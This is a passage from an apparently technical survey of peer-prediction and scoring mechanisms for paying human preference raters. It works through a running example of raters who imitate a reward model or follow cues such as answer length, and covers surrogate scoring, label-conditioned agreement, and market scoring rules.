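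The other scores mostly behave similarly. In the running example, the peer truth serum doubles every corrected figure, so honest pairs score 0.36 and cue-following pairs score 1.00. Shannon's version of mutual information widens the gap, giving honest pairs 0.10 bits and cue-following pairs 1 bit. The Bayesian truth serum with a large crowd is the exception, because its raters make a separate prediction for every pair.

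Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that students grading essays could go by length or average syllables per word, a possibility that models of peer prediction had assumed away. They also give a condition under which this does no harm: the positive Δ values for the intended judgment must add up to more than those for any alternative signal. The running example fails this condition, since the total is 0.18 for quality and 0.50 for the cue, the maximum for any two-valued signal. Frongillo and colleagues doubt that operators can fully rule out such behaviour, since raters could coordinate on something as trivial as an essay's first word. The theorems of Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown on low-effort signals imply that a cleverer formula based on ratings alone won't solve the problem in general.

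### A rater near the threshold

The guarantees for scores with two answers also assume that a rater's judgment is one answer or the other. Frongillo and colleagues found in 2025 that these guarantees can fail when raters whose beliefs come in degrees must choose between two answers. In their example, essay graders under output agreement all ended up failing every essay, while chance correction leads to a different result.

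Suppose graders' impressions follow the same bell curves as before, centred on zero, but the teacher asks graders to pass only essays with an impression above 1, which is about 24% of them. A grader whose impression is 0.9 should fail the essay. But 0.9 is well above average, so a colleague has a 33% chance of passing it, compared with 24% for a randomly chosen essay. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, passing the essay earns 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.09 on average, while failing it earns 0.67 − 0.76 = −0.09.

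The same calculation favours passing every essay with an impression above 0.27. Once some graders lower their bar, the others have reason to go lower still, and the bar slides down to zero, where half the essays pass. Frongillo and colleagues show that a bar at x can be an equilibrium only if

P(colleague's impression is below x, given that the grader's own is exactly x) = P(any impression is below x).

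With bell-curve impressions, this is true only at the median. The truth serum for small groups settles at the same point.

This is still much better than output agreement, because graders drift towards an informative pattern instead of a constant answer. But the teacher no longer decides what a pass means. Similarly, if 10% of answers were harmful under an operator's guidelines, the score would push raters towards flagging half of all answers. The problem is milder for comparisons in random order, because the right threshold there, a tie between the two answers, is also the median.

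The bell-curve result doesn't hold for every kind of item. For example, if impressions fall into three well-separated clusters, a stable bar can lie in either gap between them. An operator usually can't tell in advance whether an item is like this.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting finer grades and merging them afterwards. Graders choose among four grades, and correlated agreement counts neighbouring grades as matches. In the bell-curve example, the three boundaries between grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can then use any of them as the pass mark, which passes about 70%, 50% or 30% of essays. This gives the teacher more choice than a single bar at the median, but still doesn't allow a pass rate of exactly 24%.

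### Where these scores are useful

The main argument for these scores is that they need no known answers, so the operator can apply them to every rating. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks against known answers very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate careful work. Correlated agreement can work with as few as two raters and three items if the operator already knows which grades tend to occur together.

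They also work as intended when raters have no easier way to agree than by doing the task. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of asking whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, and Faltings and colleagues had measurements such as pollution readings in mind. An easy cue does no harm if raters disagree about it often enough. In the running example, honest pairs earn 0.13 after subtracting effort. If each rater independently misread the cue a quarter of the time, pairs following it would earn 0.125, slightly less than honest pairs. But raters who compare two chatbot answers rarely misread which one is longer, so they would seldom disagree about length.

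Experiments offer limited support. Lehmann reviews two trials of the peer truth serum, one in a class where students graded each other and one with online workers who reported on themselves. Both found small but statistically significant improvements in data quality. It isn't clear that participants understood how the method paid them, and Lehmann regards complexity as the main obstacle to testing and using these scores.

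A trial of a simpler scheme called *peer betting* gives better evidence about effort. The scheme is closely related to a market in which people bet on whether an answer will be more common than a set price implies. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one. Participants could learn more by drawing a marble from the true box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. The researchers fully explained the rewards and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy. People paid by peer betting did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the actual outcome. However, a separate study of a very similar market found no effect on honesty compared with flat pay.

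The marble experiment gave participants no easy cue to agree on, so drawing more was the natural way to improve their bets. Its results therefore apply more readily to tasks like labelling photos than to comparing essays. In preference projects, chance correction is still an easy way to stop paying raters who always click the first answer.

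## Correcting the score for the model's known errors

Raters scored against a reward model that is right 70% of the time lose pay for correct judgments where the model is wrong and gain pay for incorrect ones that repeat its mistakes. An operator who knows the model's error rates can adjust the score so that raters earn, on average, what they would have earned if scored against the truth. This works only if the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' reports. When a rater imitates the model, the reports are closely related to its errors, so the adjustment increases the reward for imitation.

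### A classifier trained on the other raters

*Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) proposes scoring each rater against a classifier, a model that sorts items into two classes. One of its examples is deciding whether a website contains adult content. The classifier learns from each item's features, so it can predict a label for an item that only one rater has labeled. Most peer prediction methods need at least two raters per item, but here the operator gives only a small random sample of items to a second rater.

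For each rater, the method has three steps.

1. The operator estimates how often the other raters' labels are wrong, using the items that two people labelled.
2. The operator trains a classifier on the other raters' labels, with a loss function that compensates for those errors.
3. The operator scores the rater's label against the classifier's prediction, again compensating for errors in the label.

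Liu and Chen prove that honest labelling is an equilibrium if the operator has enough data and the best available classifier beats guessing overall and is no worse than guessing on either class. They also remove two unwanted equilibria. If everyone gives the same answer to every item, the operator can detect this and switches to a score that penalises agreement, so a rater gains by answering differently. If all raters swap the two labels, they no longer earn as much as honest raters.

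Liu and Chen also describe a simpler version, machine output agreement, which pays a fixed sum whenever the label matches the classifier's prediction. This is plain match pay with a left-out model, and they prove that honest labelling is an equilibrium here too. The result seems to contradict the running example, where match pay averages 0.90 for imitation and 0.62 for honest judgment, even before subtracting the cost of effort.

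The difference is that the proofs give raters fewer options than real raters have. In the proofs, raters can report the label they observed, reverse it, or always give the same label. When Liu and Chen add effort to the main method, a rater who makes no effort observes a label chosen by coin flip. Honest judgment also beats the alternatives to it in the running example. But the classifier bases its predictions on features of the item, and a real rater can see the item. The proofs don't consider a rater who uses those features to predict the classifier's output.

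### Deriving the correction

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) starts from a reference answer that is sometimes wrong and corrects the score for its errors. It adapts a formula that other researchers developed for training classifiers on mislabelled data.

Let S(q, A) be the score that report q would earn if A were known to be the better answer, and S(q, B) the score if B were. S can be any proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) extends the method to reports that simply choose one of the two answers. For these reports, if each answer is equally likely to be better, S can be 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

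The model has two error rates. It picks B with probability e₁ when A is better, and picks A with probability e₀ when B is better. The corrected score R is

- if the model picks A: R = [(1 − e₀) × S(q, A) − e₁ × S(q, B)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
- if the model picks B: R = [(1 − e₁) × S(q, B) − e₀ × S(q, A)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Suppose A is better. The model picks A with probability 1 − e₁ and B with probability e₁, so the expected score is the first line times 1 − e₁ plus the second line times e₁. The terms with S(q, B) are then −(1 − e₁)e₁ and +e₁(1 − e₁), which cancel. What remains is

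S(q, A) × [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) = S(q, A),

because the bracket multiplies out to 1 − e₁ − e₀. The same steps give S(q, B) when B is better. On average, the rater therefore earns exactly what they would have earned against the truth. The formula breaks down only if e₁ + e₀ = 1, when the model's label carries no information about which answer is better.

In the running example, both error rates are 0.30. A match earns 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 and a mismatch earns −0.3 / 0.4 = −0.75, so a rater's average is

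(match rate − 0.30) / 0.40.

An honest rater matches the model 62% of the time and averages a corrected score of 0.80, which is that rater's true accuracy. The correction also removes raters' incentive to misreport their confidence. Under plain squared error, a rater who was 80% sure and saw no cue scored best by reporting 62%, but under the corrected score the best report is 80%.

The correction makes the score noisier. According to Liu and colleagues, the variance of the corrected score grows with 1 / (1 − e₁ − e₀)². In the running example, the operator would need about nine times as many pairs to measure an honest rater's accuracy as precisely as with true answers.

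### Why imitators outscore a perfect rater

The derivation assumes that whenever A is better, the model errs with probability e₁, whatever the rater reported. This requires the rater's report to be independent of the model's errors, given the truth, a condition that Liu and colleagues state in their theorem. The condition fails when the rater follows a cue that the model also follows.

| | Matches the model | Corrected score | Picks the better answer |
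|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Honest judgment | 62% | 0.80 | 80% |
| Perfect rater | 70% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Imitation | 90% | 1.50 | 66% |

The formula assumes that the model is wrong on 30% of pairs regardless of the cue, but it is wrong on about 5% of pairs where the cue points to the better answer and 79% of pairs where it points to the worse one. An imitator's right answers therefore score an average of 1.64 instead of 1, and the wrong ones score 1.24 instead of 0.

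When raters choose between two equally likely answers and the model's error rates for them are equal, the correction only rescales the match rate, so imitating the model still scores higher than judging honestly. The correction widens the gap from 0.28 to 0.70, but the gap returns to 0.28 if the operator shrinks all payments to stay within the same budget. In this case, the correction gives the operator a better estimate of honest raters' accuracy but gives raters no new reason to be honest.

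The correction makes probability forecasts less informative. Under plain squared error, a rater who sees a cue pointing to A reports 94% or 85%, depending on their careful judgment, so the operator can infer that judgment from the report. Under the corrected score, a rater who expects the model to pick A with probability m scores best by reporting (m − 0.30) / 0.40, or the nearest valid probability. Both 0.94 and 0.85 give values above 1, so the rater reports 100% in either case and the operator can no longer recover the judgment.

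An average corrected score reliably above 1 is a warning sign, since no rater can be right more than 100% of the time. A perfect rater would match the model on more than 80 of 100 pairs only about 1% of the time, while an imitator would match it on about 90.

However, a high score shows only that a rater and the model share errors. An honest rater with 80% accuracy would also match the model 90% of the time and average 1.5 if all the rater's mistakes fell on pairs that the model gets wrong. Difficult pairs could easily mislead both. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) similarly notes that when researchers check a language model against imperfect human labels, agreement can improve without any gain in accuracy.

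Imitators can also avoid the warning sign. A rater who follows the cue on half the pairs and flips a coin on the rest matches the model 70% of the time and averages exactly 1, but picks the better answer only 58% of the time. If the operator capped average pay at 1, this rater would earn as much as a perfect one without reading anything.

### Leaving out a rater's own answers

Training the reference model without a rater's own answers stops the rater from influencing the answers they are scored against. For example, suppose the reference answer is the majority verdict of three raters. Two judge honestly and agree with each other 68% of the time, while the third flips a coin. The third rater matches the verdict 66% of the time, because their vote decides it whenever the other two disagree. If the operator instead compares the third rater with one of the other two, the match rate falls to 50%.

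*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same precaution when comparing a language model with a human annotator. It treats the other annotators' majority label as correct, so that the annotator being compared has no influence on it.

Leaving a rater's answers out of the model's training data also helps meet the independence condition. A model trained on a rater's mistakes may repeat them when it labels the same items, which would make its errors depend on that rater's reports.

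Liu and Chen's 2017 method can leave answers out by group instead of by rater, using only two random groups and two classifiers. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) uses a similar split for a different purpose. In that paper, the operator learns over many rounds how large a bonus raters need, and raters might misreport now to make the operator believe that good work requires higher pay. The split is meant to remove that incentive.

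Raters can still predict a model trained without their own ratings if they know what the other raters prefer. If both groups of raters prefer longer answers, the model trained on each group's ratings rewards the other group for that preference.

Liu and Chen (2018) point out that a rater who already knows the reference answer always does better by repeating it. Leaving out the rater's answers doesn't prevent this. A cue that predicts the model's label 90% of the time gives the rater nearly the same advantage.

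### Estimating error rates without known answers

The correction needs the model's error rates, which an operator can measure with trusted answers. Without trusted answers, the operator has to infer the rates from how often people agree.

The simplest method, from *Sequential Peer Prediction*, assumes that raters are equally accurate, do at least as well as chance and make independent errors. If two raters agree on a share m of items, each is right with probability

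1/2 + √(2m − 1) / 2.

Honest raters in the running example agree with each other 68% of the time, which correctly implies that they are right 80% of the time. An operator could then work out the model's accuracy from how often these raters match the model. If they match it 62% of the time, the model must be right 70% of the time.

Liu, Wang and Chen allow different error rates for the two answers. They use three quantities: how often one report says A, how often two reports on the same item both say A, and how often three do. Suppose each pair has one answer from a newer chatbot, which is better 60% of the time, and call that answer A. If honest raters are wrong 20% of the time, the three quantities are 56%, 40% and 31.04%. The only other set of values that fits these numbers has raters wrong 80% of the time and the newer chatbot winning 40% of comparisons.

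The operator can choose between these if they know which chatbot usually wins. Agreement among four or more raters adds no further information. If A and B are equally likely to be better, as they are when the order is random, the method can't distinguish honest raters from raters who reverse every answer. Liu and Chen (2018) suggest adding some items with known labels so that the two are no longer equally likely. Defining A as the newer chatbot's answer, as in this example, would also work if one chatbot wins more often.

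Liu, Wang and Chen tested the method on 14 existing datasets of forecasts and quiz answers, using another person's report as the reference. In 9 of them, the corrected scores correlated above 0.8 with scores based on the true outcomes. Under squared error, about 40% of the people the method ranked in the top tenth belonged there. When the researchers kept only four or five answers per question, the correlation still exceeded 0.5 in about half the datasets.

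The method also understated people's errors by around 20%. In a clearer example from the 2018 paper, people judging skin lesions had error rates of 29% and 43% for the two possible answers, but the method estimated 13% and 29%. Shared mistakes could explain this, because the method counts agreement on a wrong answer as evidence of accuracy. None of these people had a reason to tailor their answers to the method, so the results are more relevant to measuring accuracy than to preventing imitation.

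### When many raters imitate

Imitation makes shared mistakes much more common, which distorts the estimated error rates. Suppose the operator in the running example uses the pair-agreement method, and some raters follow the cue. The model is frozen and is right 70% of the time.

| Share of raters who imitate | Raters' true accuracy | Raters' estimated accuracy | Model's estimated accuracy | Honest rater's score | Imitator's score |
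|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| One quarter | 77% | 79% | 83% | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| One half | 73% | 83% | 89% | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| Almost all | 66% | 100% | 90% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

As imitation spreads, the model appears more accurate and the operator corrects for fewer errors. The imitators' scores fall towards 1, so the warning sign disappears when the operator most needs it. Honest raters appear less accurate than they are. Once half the raters imitate, an operator would conclude from these figures that the model is good and that the raters are capable, apart from a few who do poor work.

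The three-way method has the same weakness. If everyone follows the cue, any two or three raters always agree, and the method's only solution is an error rate of zero. The method does detect raters who always say A, because their reports don't vary with the items, and it then pays everyone zero. Raters who follow a cue change their answers from item to item, so they look like experts.

Liu and Chen show that their 2017 method tolerates a small number of raters who don't label honestly. This number can grow with the size of the project, but more slowly, so that their share shrinks towards zero. For example, if the number grew with the square root of the number of items, it could be 100 in a project with 10,000 items and 1,000 in one with a million. The guarantee doesn't cover a habit that spreads to a tenth of all raters.

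Liu, Wang and Chen rule out cues by assuming that raters' information is independent given the truth. This excludes any "side information" that raters could use to coordinate. They write that if raters have such information, no method can elicit honest forecasts without access to true answers. Their 2018 paper leaves correlated information to future work.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) avoids estimating error rates by paying raters for the mutual information between their reports and a prediction learned from other raters' reports. This helps when many raters answer at random, because combining their reports reduces the noise. But the paper treats signals that take little effort to observe as a separate problem. If the prediction were the reward model's label in the running example, honest judgment would carry about 0.04 bits of information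 about it and the cue about 0.53 bits, so the imitator would again earn far more than the honest rater.

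## Paying only for what the model does not already say

Correcting for the model's error rates fails because the model's label is still the reference answer, so a rater who predicts it still earns more. The operator can instead treat the label as information it already has and pay raters only for what they add. One way is to compare raters with each other within each group of items that the model gave the same label. Another is to pay raters for improving on the model's forecast once someone knows which answer was better. Copying the model earns nothing under either method. But the first method still rewards raters for using shared cues that the model's label doesn't fully capture, and the second requires real outcomes.

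### Why paying for disagreement fails

A simpler scheme would pay raters whenever they disagree with the model. It would pay honest raters more than imitators, but it would pay the most to a contrarian who always picks the opposite of what the cue suggests. In the running example, an honest rater disagrees with the model on 38% of pairs, an imitator on only 10%, and the contrarian on 90%. The contrarian therefore earns 0.90 per pair while picking the better answer only 34% of the time. The contrarian's ratings carry the same information as the imitator's with the labels swapped, so the operator learns nothing new from them.

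Requiring a second rater to back up the disagreement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the operator pays 1 when two raters choose the same answer and the model chose the other one. Two honest raters earn the payment on 22% of pairs. A contrarian paired with an honest rater earns it on 34% (0.9 × 0.38), so a rater in a completely honest group would gain by becoming a contrarian, even before counting the effort saved. Two contrarians would earn it on 90%.

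Both rules reward raters for any disagreement with the model. An operator needs a score that rewards disagreement only on the pairs where the model is wrong.

### Paying for each layer of information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, worked out how to pay people for information that takes effort to get when easily obtained information already makes them agree. They assume that people who know more can also predict what people who know less would say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who knows the answer is Maine probably also knows that most people will say Florida, while people who say Florida don't know about Maine. This asymmetry lets a payment rule distinguish expert answers from popular ones. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorems show that reports alone can't do this in general.

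In the main example, ten people grade an essay. They can look at its length, its writing or its quality, and judging quality also reveals the other two. Every grader judges the length correctly, and each is right about the writing 90% of the time and about the quality 70% of the time. Good writing and good quality go together in 80% of essays.

A grader who reports length, writing and quality shares 0.9305 units of information with a colleague, while one who reports only length and writing shares 0.9190, nearly 99% as much. A rule that paid for total shared information would therefore give graders almost no reason to judge quality.

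Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay for each layer separately:

- what the grader's report reveals about a colleague's view of the length
- what it reveals about the colleague's view of the writing, once the length is known
- what it reveals about the colleague's view of the quality, once the length and writing are known

For the quality layer, a grader who judged quality scores 0.0115, which is 2.8 times the 0.0041 scored by one who stopped at the writing. Both scores are so small that the operator has to multiply them by a large weight to cover the graders' effort. Kong and Schoenebeck suppose that two skilled graders need 5 units of effort to judge quality and the other eight need 10. The cheapest weights that work are then about 424 for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. A skilled grader earns about 5 for judging quality but only 1.86 for stopping at the writing, which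 takes 2 units of effort. The other eight can't earn enough to cover their effort whatever they do, so the operator pays only for the two skilled graders' work. A weight of 424 also magnifies any error in estimating these small scores.

In practice, the operator has reports rather than probabilities. When each grader marks several essays, Kong and Schoenebeck group essays with the same cheap signals, such as those with no typos, and measure chance-corrected agreement within each group. Graders who give every typo-free essay a high mark agree just as often about two different typo-free essays as about the same one, so the correction cancels their pay. Graders must also report the cheap signals, and the operator must know which signals are cheap or have enough reports to work it out.

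### Comparing raters on items with the same label

A reward model gives the operator a signal for every pair without asking anyone. Zhang and colleagues use AI labels in this way to catch crowdworkers who copy a chatbot. Their method, the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, is a *conditional score*, which counts only the agreement between raters that the model's answer doesn't explain. The operator groups items by model label and calculates correlated agreement within each group, so the agreement that the score subtracts always comes from two items with the same label. The operator then averages the groups' scores, weighted by how common each label is.

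A rater who copies the label exactly gives the same answer to every item in a group. That rater agrees with a colleague as often when they rate the same item as when they rate different items in the group, and so earns 0 on average. A rater who always gives the opposite of the label also earns 0 on average.

Suppose the model picks A in the running example. An honest rater also picks A 62% of the time. Two honest raters agree 68% of the time when they judge the same pair, and 52.9% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²) when they judge two different pairs for which the model picked A. They earn the difference, 0.151.

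If a rater is right with probability p and the model with probability q, two honest raters earn

2 × (2p − 1)² × q × (1 − q).

This is the formula for Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, with the model's accuracy replacing the share of items on which A is right. Pay falls as the model improves because raters have less to add. If the model were right 95% of the time, honest pairs would earn 0.034, less than their effort cost of 0.05. The operator could raise the pay or send raters the pairs on which the model is least certain.

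Suppose two raters each guess the model's label correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, perhaps because they have different ideas of which responses the model scores highly. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. They also agree 82% of the time when they rate different pairs that the model labels the same way, so they earn 0.

Raters who follow the same cue make the same mistakes, and they agree on every pair. Their answers on different pairs with the same label match only 82% of the time, so they earn 0.18, more than honest raters. The table shows a rater's average earnings after subtracting effort.

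| | Partner judges honestly | Partner follows the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Rater judges honestly | 0.101 | −0.050 |
| Rater follows the cue | 0 | 0.180 |

Conditioning on the label still makes honest judgment much more stable. Honest judgment earns a rater the most when more than 69% of the other raters are honest, compared with 93% under ordinary chance correction. A single cue-follower among honest raters earns nothing, because the cue carries no information about quality beyond the model's label. But a group that already follows the cue is paid more than an honest group, and no member gains by abandoning the cue.

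### When raters share errors that the label misses

If a shared cue predicts the model's label with probability c, raters who all follow the cue earn a score of 2c(1 − c). They earn nothing if the cue always predicts the label, 0.42 if it predicts the label 70% of the time, and 0.50 if it is unrelated to the label. In the running example, the cue would have to predict the label about 95% of the time before a group of honest raters earned more than a group following the cue.

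Raters could therefore earn the most by agreeing on a rule unrelated to quality or the model, such as always choosing the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. They would first have to coordinate, since a rater who follows such a rule alone earns nothing if the others judge honestly. The danger is greatest where raters already share a habit, such as preferring longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues state two assumptions that would rule out these problems. Once the operator knows the model's label:

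- a rater's cheap signal must tell the operator almost nothing more about the right answer
- two raters' cheap signals must be almost unrelated, even after the right answer is also known

The cue in the running example exactly satisfies the requirement about the right answer but fails the requirement about two raters' signals. Two raters who follow the cue both match the model's label on 90% of pairs, whereas two unrelated signals with the same accuracy would both match it on 81%.

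If both assumptions hold approximately, no strategy can beat honest reporting by more than a fixed margin. The margin is

(ε + ε₁ + ε₂) × k² + (ε₁ + ε₂) × k³,

where k is the number of possible answers, ε measures how far the two cheap signals depend on each other, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far each depends on the right answer. With two answers and all three errors at just 0.01, the margin is 0.28. Honest pairs in the running example earn 0.302 on the same scale, which is twice the one used above. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the model's label blocks nearly all of the correlation.

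A much weaker assumption is enough if raters use only what Zhang and colleagues call *naive strategies*. Such a rater judges some items honestly and, on the rest, copies a low-effort signal or answers at random. Honest reporting then scores best as long as two careful judgments share more information, given the label, than two low-effort signals do or than a low-effort signal shares with a careful judgment. The running example fails this condition too, with 0.302 where it needs more than 0.36, but it would pass if the cue predicted the label more than about 92% of the time.

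The weaker assumption doesn't cover raters who read carefully and then blend their judgment with a low-effort signal. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which blending earns more than honest reporting. With one choice of their numbers, two honest raters agree on 90% of items and would agree on 62% by chance, so they earn the difference, 0.28. If each reports "no" only when their judgment and their low-effort signal are both "no", they agree on every item and would agree on 68% by chance, so they earn 0.32.

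Zhang and colleagues present this case as proof that the stronger assumptions are necessary, but it breaks another assumption of their model, that a rater's judgment and low-effort signal are unrelated once the right answer is known. The careful judgments in this case also have no connection to the right answer. The running example satisfies this other assumption and still rewards cue-followers most, so it is better evidence that shared errors are dangerous.

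An operator who suspects a particular cue can also condition on it. If the operator groups pairs by which answer is longer instead of by the model's label, honest raters earn 0.162 and raters who choose by length earn 0. For an operator who doesn't know which chatbot workers are copying, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each suspected chatbot and using the lowest. Applied to length and the reward model's label, this rule gives honest raters 0.151 and raters who follow either cue nothing. It can't remove the reward for a cue that the operator hasn't thought of.

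### Tests on toxicity and preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two existing collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small model from each of the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families each labelled the same items three times.

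The stronger assumptions failed. Two sets of labels from the same model were still related after Zhang and colleagues conditioned on a third set from that model. When they conditioned on a different model from the one a cheater had copied, much of the correlation between the copied labels and human labels often remained.

The weaker assumption held up much better when they conditioned on the model that the cheater had copied. Two people's labels then shared more information than a person's and a model's did in every dataset, and nearly always more than two models' did. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of its labels shared 0.256 and two people's labels shared 0.225, so a group of raters who all copied GPT-4 would have scored higher than a group of honest ones. This exception matters because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and preference comparisons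 are the task for which an operator would most want the method.

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Each of three kinds of cheater made up as much as 20% of the workers: those who copied a language model, those who answered at random, and those who almost always gave the dataset's most common answer. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives average results on the preference data. In each row, the operator conditioned on fresh labels from the model the cheaters copied.

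| Model copied | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximization | Agreement against the model | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The conditional score had a clear advantage only for GPT-4, where it was also steadier. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, compared with 0.43 or lower for correlated agreement, which in those trials usually scored cheaters above real workers. For the other four models, expectation-maximization did as well or slightly better, probably because labels from weaker models differ enough from human ones to stand out anyway.

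The "agreement against the model" rule pays two raters for agreeing only when the model chose something else. Its results varied widely, and its AUC fell to 0.47 when cheaters copied GPT-3.5 on the toxicity question. A worker who answers at random often differs from the model and sometimes agrees with a partner by chance, so the rule rewards random answers as if they were independent judgments.

Although the assumption failed, the method worked against GPT-4 cheaters because they were a minority. The operator usually compared each cheater with a real worker, and the cheater's GPT-4 labels added little to predicting that worker's answers once the operator had conditioned on GPT-4's output. The results therefore show only that the method can find a few imitators in a mostly honest workforce.

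The simulated cheaters also couldn't learn. Nobody was paid based on the score, so nobody had a reason to look for a cue the operator had missed. Some of the real workers may have been careless or used chatbots, which would lower the measured AUC.

Conditioning takes little extra work. Zhang and colleagues found that conditioning beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every setting when a model labelled half the items, and sometimes with only a fifth of them labelled. An operator who already has a reward model can use it to label every item. The operator also knows which model raters were paid to match, but not which cue or chatbot they use to predict it.

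They also warn that the method could reward the wrong thing if AI labels became much more accurate than human ones. The agreement that remained between people after conditioning on such a model might be mostly shared mistakes.

### Paying for improvement on the model's forecast

If the operator eventually learns which answer was better, it doesn't have to compare raters with each other at all. It can show the rater the model's forecast, ask for a new one, and pay

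(model's forecast − outcome)² − (rater's forecast − outcome)².

The model's part of this formula doesn't depend on the rater's report. The rest is ordinary squared error, so raters still do best by reporting what they believe. A rater who repeats the model's forecast earns 0 on every pair.

In the running example, the model gives 70% to the answer it ranks higher, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. A careful rater should raise that forecast to 90% if they agree with the model and lower it to 37% if they disagree. This reduces the expected squared error to 0.143, so careful judgment earns 0.067, just above the effort cost of 0.05. A rater who reports 90% for whichever answer the cue suggests loses 0.072 per pair on average, because the cue adds no information and the report is overconfident.

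Robin Hanson's *market scoring rules* apply the same idea to a series of forecasters, each of whom may change the current forecast. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each forecaster as, in effect, paying the previous forecaster's score and receiving their own. In the logarithmic version, the payoff is

b × log(p′ / p),

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change for the outcome that occurred, and b sets the stakes. Someone who raises an answer from 70% to 90% gains 0.25b if it turns out to be better and loses 1.10b if it doesn't.

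Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, extend this from single forecasts to whole models. They were responding to the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve the company's film predictions by 10%. An improvement of 9.9% earned nothing, and competitors had every reason to keep their methods secret. Abernethy and Frongillo propose publishing the current model and letting anyone replace it with a better one. When the operator reveals the test data, each participant's profit is

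(loss of the model they found) − (loss of the model they left).

Someone who leaves the model unchanged makes no profit. In the sum of everyone's profits, the intermediate losses cancel, leaving the loss of the first model minus the loss of the last. The operator therefore pays only for the overall improvement.

For preference data, the published model could be the reward model, and the test data could be a set of trusted comparisons. Few raters could retrain a reward model, but an operator could estimate how much each person's ratings reduced its loss on those comparisons. Min and colleagues' influence functions estimate roughly this for a single rating.

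Participants can also lose money if their change makes the model worse. Abernethy and Frongillo therefore require a deposit large enough to cover the worst possible loss, and suggest vouchers for people who don't want to risk their own money. An operator who pays raters by the hour would probably have to subtract losses from a bonus.

The order in which people contribute also affects their pay. If a second honest rater sees the first one's forecast in the running example, the second earns only 0.039, less than the effort cost, because both judgments are evidence about the same thing and the second adds less. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) explains that forecasters earn most by revealing their information as soon as possible when it is independent once the outcome is known, as it is here, and by waiting when separate pieces are useful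 only in combination. For example, if two people each privately flip a coin and the question is whether the coins match, the first report gives no information about the answer, which becomes known only with the second.

The same paper proves that, under the logarithmic rule, the expected reward for revealing information is its mutual information with the outcome, given everything already public. Like the conditional score, market scoring therefore rewards information beyond the model's label, but it measures information about the truth rather than about a colleague's answer. In the running example, honest judgment adds about 0.24 bits of information about the truth, and the cue adds none, however many raters follow it.

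### What the forecast contains

A rater paid for improving on the model reports a forecast that combines the model's view with their own. Based only on their own judgment, a rater who thinks the model's preferred answer is worse would give it a 20% chance of being better. Reporting 37% pays best, because the model's preference is also evidence. Always reporting only their own judgment would earn the rater 0.050, which only just covers the effort, instead of 0.067.

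An operator who knows the model's forecast can recover the rater's own judgment from the rater's report. If the rater reports 37%, the odds are about 7 to 12, and the model's forecast of 70% gives odds of 7 to 3. Dividing the rater's odds by the model's gives 1 to 4, or 20%, which is what the rater would have reported without the model. This works only if raters combine evidence correctly and their errors are independent of the model's. An operator who skips this step and trains the next reward model on the combined forecasts counts the old model's forecast twice.

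Showing raters the model's forecast may also change how they judge. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers adopted many of GPT-4's suggestions without being paid to do so. An operator could avoid this by collecting the rater's own choice first and combining it with the model's forecast automatically.

As with other proper scoring rules, the outcome must come from outside the model. If the outcome were the reward model's label, a rater who saw the forecast could report 100% for the model's preferred answer and earn 0.09 every time, while an honest rater who reported 80% for the answer they judged better would lose 0.178 on average.

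### The influence limiter

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami base each rater's influence on how much their ratings improve predictions. They study websites that recommend items such as films or articles, where a seller might create fake accounts to promote a product. The website predicts whether a particular user will like an item and updates its prediction after each rating. If the user later rates the item, the website can calculate how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction error.

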